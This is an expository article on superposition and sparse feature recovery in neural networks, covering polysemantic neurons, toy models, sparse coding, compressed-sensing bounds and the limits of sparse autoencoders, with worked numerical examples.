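# Sparse Features in Neural Networks: The Argument from Superposition and the Record of Sparse Dictionaries

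## Neurons, features and the argument for sparsity

A neural network is a program that learns its settings, called weights, from examples. Anyone with a copy can inspect every weight and every number the network computes between input and output. But the numbers are unlabelled, and a person could know all of them without knowing how the network recognised a dog or finished a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks do such things by breaking them into parts and working out what each part does.

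Researchers have found it hard to decide which parts to break a neural network into. Neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. This suggests training a second model to separate the mixed signals into a long list of cleaner ones, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers still disagree about whether these signals are the ones the original network uses.

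### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The list a layer puts out for a given network input is the layer's activation. If the list has m numbers, the activation is a point in m-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

Most language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function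 such as the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds the product to the residual stream.

A direction is an arrow of length one in the activation space. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction, and is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. With three neurons, the dot product of the activation (3, 0, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4. A single neuron is also a direction, since the dot product of an activation with (1, 0, 0) is the first neuron's value.

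Not every layer has neurons in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we apply any reversible linear transformation to a model's word vectors and build the reverse transformation into the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, although each position in a vector now holds something different. There is therefore no reason to study position 57 of a word vector or the residual stream over any other direction. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The paper calls such a set of directions a privileged basis. In a layer that has one, it makes sense to ask what a neuron means, though the answer may not be tidy.

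### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. Examples might be "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". They also considered counting only concepts that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

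The linear representation hypothesis describes how a layer holds its features. Each feature has a fixed direction w and, on any given input, a value f that measures how strongly the feature is present. The activation h is approximately the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + ⋯

The sum has one term for each of the d features. A model may need many layers of nonlinear processing to work out whether a text is in French, but the hypothesis concerns only how a layer stores the answer. The weak version is that models store many features this way, and the strong version is that they store practically everything this way.

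One reason to expect features to lie along directions is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

Reading a value back is easy as long as the directions are at right angles. The dot product of w₁ with the whole activation is

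w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) + ⋯

and perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so everything after f₁ vanishes. If the directions overlap, the other active features leak into the reading. This leakage is interference. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer with more features than that cannot avoid some overlap.

### Cats, cars and the 2020 reading

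The trouble with neurons became a central concern of the field through work on an image model. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. They were mainly optimistic, and proposed, as an openly speculative claim, that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are often single neurons. Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. Images synthesised to excite such a neuron contained curves, different neurons in the family responded in turn as a curve was rotated, and hand-written weights based on the same principle behaved much like the learned ones.

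Other neurons responded to several unrelated things. One, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthesised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests the neuron was not detecting a visual pattern they share, such as the roundness of headlights and eyes. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They wanted to work out the network's algorithms from the connections between neurons, and polysemantic neurons make this difficult. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

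A second case seemed to show where polysemantic neurons come from. In mixed4c, a middle layer, the team found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. They expected another clean car detector in the next layer, but the neuron's outgoing connections spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues inferred that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate". Had the network been unable to tell cars from dogs in the first place, muddled neurons would have been unavoidable, but here it had a clean car neuron and then blended it with something else. They suggested that this saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can still work out which of the two was present, and the network gets an extra feature without spending a neuron on it. They named the phenomenon superposition, and hoped that someone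 would find a way to "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or to train networks that never mixed them. (In October 2026 one of the six, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdrew this reading of the evidence.)

Researchers turned away from neurons partly because of the cat-and-car neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other observations that contributed: representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, and facts appeared to be spread over many neurons.

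### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about feature directions, and a network can show one without the other. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a layer of two neurons and two features.

Suppose first that "cat" lies along neuron A and "car" along neuron B, so that each neuron has one meaning. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, so that "cat" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "car" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron B now fires for both cats and cars, which makes it polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so no information is lost. If an image contains a cat at strength 2 and a car at strength 1, the activation is (0.71, 2.12). Its dot product is 2 with the cat direction and 1 with the car direction, which are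 the original strengths. The layer holds two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes back would give each neuron one meaning again.

If the same two neurons store a third feature, no rotation can separate all three, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions. The layer is then in superposition in the strict sense, provided that the features' values can still be read downstream: it stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues require both overlap and readability, because a layer could also mix its features so that they can't be recovered. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small artificial networks they trained.

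A better set of m axes is enough to separate the features in a rotated layer, but a layer in superposition needs more than m directions and a rule for deciding which of them are in use on a given input.

### Sparse codes before language models

Neuroscience had such a rule by the 1990s. "Sparse" means mostly zero, and a sparse code describes each item with a few entries from a large stock. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) conjectured that natural images have this kind of structure. They wrote each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns. An algorithm learned the patterns by minimizing the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows when many weights are active at once. It found the weights that minimized this total for each patch, then adjusted the patterns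 slightly to lower the average total.

Olshausen and Field first tested sparse coding on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns even when they overlapped. They then trained it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the 192 patterns it learned were short, oriented edges at particular places and scales, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Principal components analysis, the standard method for finding perpendicular directions of greatest variation, had not produced similar patterns. Sparse coding also allows more patterns than the input has dimensions, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines that case.

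Two decades later, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several meanings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, learned from the words that occur around it, so "tie" gets one vector for the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening. They argued that this vector is close to a weighted average of the vectors the separate senses would have had, with each sense weighted by how often people use it. They proved this for a simplified statistical model of text, then tested it by merging pairs of unrelated words into single made-up words, retraining the vectors and comparing them with the predicted averages. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which took in about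 90% of the vocabulary.

Infinitely many sums give the same vector, so knowing that a vector is a sum is not enough to identify its parts. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making words share parts, so that the direction for the clothing sense of "tie" should also help to build "shoe" and "jacket". They searched for about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, such that each 300-dimensional word vector was approximately a sum of at most five. The five atoms for "tie" lay near words for clothes, league seasons, goalless scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. They noted that the last one or two atoms of a word were often mistakes. Allowing more than five mostly added atoms that matched no sense, and about 100 of the atoms seemed to have no meaning. Still, the method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking a word's true senses from a list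 of 20.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, counts this work among the origins of the modern idea of superposition. Extending the method from word vectors to language models takes only a small change. A layer's activations replace the word vectors, and researchers look for a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from just a few of them.

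### The argument in five steps

Such a set of directions is a sparse dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and I use separate words because the argument is about whether the two coincide. Here d is the number of features, m the number of dimensions, k the number of features active at once and n the number of latents. Arora and colleagues had m = 300 and n of about 2,000, with at most five atoms per word. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) connects superposition, sparse coding and tests of interpretability in a similar argument, for brains as well as artificial networks. For a language model, the case for sparse dictionaries runs as follows.

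1. Concepts are directions. A layer's activation is a sum of fixed feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, as the linear representation hypothesis has it.

2. There are more of them than dimensions. Because d is larger than m, the directions must overlap, and no rotation of the axes can give every feature a neuron of its own.

3. Few are active at once. A sentence about tax law involves a tiny part of what a model can represent, so k is far smaller than d.

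4. A sparse decomposition can therefore recover them. If a dictionary rebuilds activations accurately from a few latents at a time, its latents will line up with the features that produced those activations, without anyone having named the features in advance.

5. What it recovers is what the model computes with. Later layers read these same directions, and an explanation in terms of latents is faithful: it matches the steps by which the model produces its output, and not only the output. Shi and colleagues place this three levels above step 4 on their six-level scale of claims about features, and ask of it that the explanation correctly predict the effects of changes to which nobody had fitted it.

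## How a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions

Step 2 of the argument, that a layer has more features than dimensions, depends on step 3, that few features are active at once. Overlapping directions interfere, and if most features were active most of the time, the interference would obscure their values. Elhage and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes the overlap worthwhile despite the interference. They trained toy models, networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, on artificial data whose features they had chosen. The main reason to study toy models is that nobody has a list of the true features for a language model.

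### The toy model

The network compresses d feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore them. Each value in the input f is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W, with one column for each feature's direction, produces the activation h = Wf, which is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis in compact form. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a learned constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU:

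f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

L = I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + ⋯ + I_d(f_d − f̂_d)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. Elhage and colleagues varied the importances and the sparsity, and trained the same network without the ReLU for comparison.

One set of runs used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. The network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when features were active all the time. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones, and at high sparsity every feature shared its dimensions with others.

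A small example from Shi and colleagues shows why the ReLU matters. A layer has one dimension and two features, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let p be 0.05. If the layer keeps the first feature and drops the second, the squared error is 1 whenever the second feature is 1, which averages to 0.05. The layer can instead store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

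| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Values read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are active, so its average error is 2p² = 0.005, a tenth of the error from dropping one feature. R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout reproduces, is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95, and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A linear readout, which can only rescale and shift h, never gets an R² above 0.5, because half the variation in h comes from the other feature. Researchers often train a linear readout, called a linear probe, to check whether a layer represents something. Such a probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer stores well.

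The same thing happens with many features. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into a benefit from representing features and a cost from interference. Without the ReLU, every pair of overlapping directions adds a cost of Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², and storing more than m features never pays. With the ReLU, when feature i alone is active at strength 1, its interference with feature j costs

Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

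A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss. A small positive overlap adds nothing either if the bias is negative enough to cancel it, but that bias also shrinks the values of active features. As the data gets sparser, the loss depends more on inputs with only one active feature, where this filtering works best.

### A sharp transition

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one dimension to see when the features begin to share it. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often the features were active, from every input to one in a hundred. The second feature was either ignored, given the dimension to itself, or made to share it with the first, with the two pointing in opposite directions. The borders between these outcomes were mostly sharp. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement.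 The optimum jumps from one arrangement to another where their loss curves cross, which they compared to a phase change in physics.

The exact borders depend on the set-up. Redwood Research, a safety research group that replicated these experiments, found that the diagram looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found another outcome in which the layer stores a blend of the two features, giving both a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign. This happens when both features are important and often active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, describes a partial regime in larger networks, where the stored directions already overlap but the network still drops some features.

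### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues measured the number of dimensions per stored feature in a model with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. The number stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, though they had expected no particular pattern. The features had formed opposite pairs, like the +1 and −1 above, with one dimension for each pair.

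They then defined a measure for single features:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / [(ŵᵢ·w₁)² + (ŵᵢ·w₂)² + ⋯ + (ŵᵢ·w_d)²]

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the layer represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including i itself, extend along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The trained features' D values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for four features at the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, and 2/5 for pentagons. Each fraction is the shape's number of dimensions divided by its number of corners. Separate shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape.

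The shapes resemble the arrangements that mutually repelling electric charges form on a sphere, an old problem in physics. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their model. Later work supports that suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective puts the shared features into a single large block, and that correlated features can form clusters and rings.

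Correlation between features also affected their directions in the original experiments. Features that always occurred together usually got perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there was no room, and some pairs shared a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. This fits the guess in *Zoom In* about why the network mixes cars with dogs.

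### The price of overlap

A triangle of directions lets a two-dimensional layer hold three features, but the readout is exact only when at most one is active. The three directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, the dot products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero and recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout finds the right features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

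Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point of the plane. Banning colours that use all three components removes the ambiguity but also excludes salmon and white.

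No arrangement of directions avoids interference altogether. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least

d(d − m)/m

counting each pair twice. The bound follows from the matrix WᵀW, which lists every dot product between two directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, and the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared entries, is smallest when they are equal, at d²/m. Subtracting the d diagonal ones leaves the bound. The triangle meets it exactly: six ordered pairs with a squared overlap of 1/4 make 1.5, and 3(3 − 2)/2 is also 1.5.

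For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound on total squared overlap is 90,000. Averaged over about 100 million ordered pairs, this gives a squared overlap of 0.0009, or a typical overlap of 0.03. A single unwanted feature at strength 1 therefore shifts a reading by only about 0.03. If the overlaps have random signs, 20 other active features shift it by about 0.13, and 200 shift it by about 0.42, which is enough to confuse an inactive feature with an active one. The number of features active at once therefore limits such a layer much more than the total number it stores.

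Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for the toy model's own readout when features are either on or off and their directions are spread out evenly enough. If the active features are chosen at random, the readout identifies all of them with high probability as long as their number is at most on the order of m/log d. If the readout has to work for every possible selection, the limit drops to the order of √m. With the figures above, and ignoring constants, these limits are about 100 and 30 active features. The guarantees assume the directions are known and don't cover how to find them.

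Interference also makes a network easier to attack. When feature directions overlap, many tiny changes to other features can add up and alter the reading of a given feature, which cannot happen in a layer without superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks when superposition formed.

### From storing features to computing with them

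So far the layer only stores values and returns them. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, and step 5 of the argument is that it does this with the recovered features. If neurons can compute only one thing at a time, superposition would be a way of packing features between computations, and the computations themselves might be understood by examining one neuron at a time.

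Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that had to output the absolute value of each input feature. This normally takes two ReLU neurons per feature, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). The network had 40 neurons, enough for 20 features, but its input had 100 features of steadily falling importance. When features were common, each neuron served one feature. When each feature was active on 3% of inputs, a few neurons served many unimportant features and each of the others served one. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

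They worked out part of how the network did this. One neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, then feeds A's output with weight 1/2 and B's output with weight 2. If B is active at −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. If A is active at 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a large error of 4 to B's. Another neuron prevents this error by pushing B's output below zero whenever A is positive, and the ReLU at the output then sets it to zero.

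Beyond this one small trained example, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how far such sharing could go in principle. Their task is to compute, for every pair of d on-or-off features, whether both are on. The obvious method uses one neuron, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), for each pair, so 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires only when at least two features in its subset are on. A readout checks whether features 1 and 2 are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose that feature 1 is on, feature 2 is off and an unrelated feature 3 is on. Any neuron connected to all three fires, even though feature 2 is off. But few of the neurons connected to 1 and 2 are also connected to 3, so the average stays close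 to zero. The method works only if few features are on at once, because nearly every neuron would fire if many were on.

For a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log d, where d is the total number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the second theorem shows that it grows roughly as √d, although the abstract gives the weaker figure of d to the power 2/3. These results apply to very large d. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of the logarithm in the first result is about 25 billion for a million features. Using one neuron per pair would require 500 billion, so the saving at that size is about twentyfold at best, ignoring constant factors.

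Hänni and colleagues also proved that all the pairwise combinations can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, if one knows the weights and chooses the readout accordingly. Being able to read "both are on" from a trained layer's neurons therefore does not show that training put the combination there, or that later layers use it.

### A limit on computation

For a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m, so a layer can represent exponentially many on-or-off features as long as only a fixed number are active at once. A network can compute far fewer features than it can represent. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, put the limit at about m²/log m computed features for a network of width m.

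The limit exists because a network's weights have to encode which features it computes. A list of c pairwise combinations can be in any of c! orders, and specifying one order takes about c log c bits. A network with a few layers of width m has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, c log c can't be much more than m². Ignoring constants, solving for c with m = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms gives a limit of about 100,000 features.

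Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, computing c such combinations with on the order of √c · log c neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to a network design that must handle any task in the family. A single, very regular task, such as Hänni and colleagues' task of combining all pairs, can need fewer neurons, so the two results don't conflict. An ordinary language model's computations presumably follow no such simple rule, so the limit may still be a rough guide to how many features it can compute. The limit allows many more computed features than neurons, but far fewer than the exponential number a layer could store.

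How wide a layer must be also depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, studied random directions and a separate readout unit for each pair, with k features active at once. Keeping the expected number of wrong answers near zero takes about 16k log d dimensions with a simple threshold halfway between "one on" and "both on". Getting every answer right with high probability takes only about 2k log d if the threshold is tuned. Part of the gap arises because the readouts share the same interference, so errors come in bunches: one unlucky set of directions can produce a great many at once, which raises the average while most draws have none. (The figures hold when k grows much more slowly than d.)

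### The dispute over trained networks

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a case where it did. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, and it achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. But they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation".

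Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found where the advantage came from. The original network had a residual stream, into which a fixed random matrix wrote the 100 features along slightly overlapping directions. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

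y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where M mixes a little of each feature into the others' targets. The network could thus lower its loss by fitting the unintended second term. On a clean target, with M set to zero, the advantage vanished for sparse inputs, and the loss returned to the 0.083 per feature that comes from ignoring half the features. A network trained with the mixing term fell back to the same level as soon as they fine-tuned it without. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. They could not fully explain the trained weights, but these controls leave little of the original evidence standing.

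In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then kept the clean target and changed the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With the usual squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. One error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of size 1/2 under the squared error, but as much as 16 of them under the fourth power, so ignoring a feature raises the loss much more than computing many features slightly wrongly. The other powers above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

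The trained network uses a code in which each feature strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activity that one feature produces onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the network's largest output switched to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network with three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's, whereas computing half the features perfectly gives a loss 28 times the trained network's.

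This is much better evidence than a low loss alone, because it includes a mechanism and an intervention that confirms it, and the code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. But producing this code took an unusual loss, whereas the absolute-value network shared its neurons under an ordinary squared error. Two differences might explain the contrast. The absolute-value network's outputs pass through a bias and a ReLU, which remove small interference, while the 50-neuron network's outputs are plain weighted sums. Its features were also much rarer in the runs with the most sharing, active on one input in a thousand instead of one in 50. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which involves neither of these losses, so the toy results show only that training can find shared computations under some conditions.

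### Evidence from language models

A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, a regularity called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference between features in superposition explains part of this law. They trained toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with some features more frequent than others, and used a penalty on the size of the weights to control how many features the model stored.

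With a strong penalty, the model stored only the most frequent features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. How fast the loss fell as the layer widened then depended on how quickly frequency declined from the most common features to the rarest. With the penalty reversed, so that it pushed every direction toward length one, the model stored all the features with overlaps. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because when many directions share the layer's m dimensions fairly evenly, their average squared overlap is close to 1/m. The same data could produce either result, so sparse features alone do not guarantee heavy superposition, which also depends on the training procedure.

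Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and looked at the output head, the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each token. They found that the models represented all the tokens, with overlaps of about the predicted size, even though a vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the activation has at most a few thousand dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the fitted loss fell as the width m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Doubling the width would then cut this part of the loss by a little under half.

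The output head is a special case, however, because its designers decided in advance that it should distinguish 50,000 items and so built in a large d. Whether the middle layers hold more concepts than dimensions is a separate question, and those layers have no vocabulary list from which to count concepts. Shi and colleagues add that a matching exponent does not establish that interference causes the scaling.

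Evidence about the middle layers would have to come from their behavior. Deep computation in superposition needs error correction, because small interference in one layer would otherwise grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues' construction for deep networks therefore includes layers that push nearly correct values back to clean ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites another 2026 paper by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports signs of feature-specific error correction when activations in large language models are perturbed.

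Elhage and colleagues relied mainly on polysemantic neurons to connect their toy models with real networks. Their models predict that clean and polysemantic neurons can exist in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1. They also predict more mixing where features are rarer, which could explain why InceptionV1's later layers, whose features are more specialised, have more polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the polygons would.

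But neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has room for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, studied small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights put some features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there through training. Lecomte and colleagues called this incidental polysemanticity. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would still share a neuron. A neuron that responds to cats and cars looks the same whether its polysemanticity is incidental or comes from superposition.

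Counting features could distinguish the two, because researchers can accurately recover more than m features only if the layer is in superposition. Counting is easy in the toy models, where the columns of W are the feature directions. In a language model, researchers have only the activations and must first use them to find the directions.

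## When sparsity makes hidden features recoverable

According to step 4 of the argument, a dictionary that rebuilds activations accurately from a few latents at a time will align with the model's features. Recovering those features involves two problems. The easier one is to work out which features produced an activation, and how strongly, if the feature directions are already known. Mathematicians showed in 2006 when that is possible. The harder problem is to find the directions as well.

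### Reading an activation when the directions are known

In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the first two are active at strength 1. Dot products and a ReLU recover both at only half their strength, but the activation still determines the correct values. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so every set of values that produces this activation has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If values can't be negative, t is at least 0. The values add up to 2 + 3t, so the set with the smallest total is (1, 1, 0), which is what the layer stored.

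The general method, basis pursuit, picks the code whose absolute values have the smallest sum among all the codes that reproduce an activation. A computer can minimize this sum efficiently, whereas searching directly for the code with the fewest active features would mean trying a vast number of combinations. In 2006 David Donoho, and Emmanuel Candès with several colleagues, proved that minimizing the sum finds the sparsest code under broad conditions, and their results became the basis of the field of compressed sensing. If at most k of d features are active and the feature directions are suitable, basis pursuit recovers every such code exactly from a layer with only on the order of k log(d/k) dimensions. Random directions are suitable with very high probability.

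A network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums, though, rather than solving an optimization problem for each input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within a small error, whichever k features are active. They proved that on the order of k² log d dimensions are enough and nearly as many are necessary.

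The square comes from the worst case, in which all the other active features shift a reading the same way. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow as k². The lower bound was harder to prove, because a network can read a feature along a different direction from the one in which it stores it. Garg and colleagues showed that even with this freedom, if the layer is too narrow, the readout for some feature overlaps noticeably with the directions of many others, and at least half of those shift the reading the same way.

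For a million features with 100 active at once, and ignoring constants, the two formulas give very different widths:

k ln(d/k) = 100 × 9.2 ≈ 920

k² ln d = 10,000 × 13.8 ≈ 138,000

Many language models have layers wider than the first figure, but none comes near the second. However, while 138,000 dimensions are enough, fewer might also be enough. The lower bound applies only when k is about as small as log d, so it doesn't show that 100 active features need that many dimensions. It does apply to ten active features, for which the formulas give about 115 dimensions for basis pursuit and between 500 and 1,400 for the linear map.

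The square is needed to cover every combination of active features. When the active features are a random selection, their interference partly cancels, and the guarantees of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for on-or-off features need only about k log d dimensions. A simple readout may therefore work on most inputs and fail on some. The difference between the two kinds of readout also matters for step 5, because a researcher with an optimizer could recover features that the model's next layer can't read accurately in one step.

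### What a one-pass encoder misses

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations through a wide, mostly inactive hidden layer. Its encoder computes each latent's value by taking a weighted sum of the activation, adding a bias and applying a ReLU or a similar function. Its decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value. The encoder's single pass is much faster than the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field, which solves a new optimization problem for every input. Statisticians call this approach amortized inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all the inputs it later processes. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap.

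O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder can't exactly recover every code when two or more features may be active and d is larger than m. The triangle shows why. Before the ReLU, the first latent's value must be 1 when feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, and at most 0 when feature 2 alone is active. This value is a weighted sum, so when both are active, it is 1 plus whatever feature 2 contributes. It must still be 1, so feature 2 must contribute 0. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so each latent would have to respond to its own feature and ignore the other two. This is impossible because it takes three independent readings, and a two-dimensional activation supplies only two.

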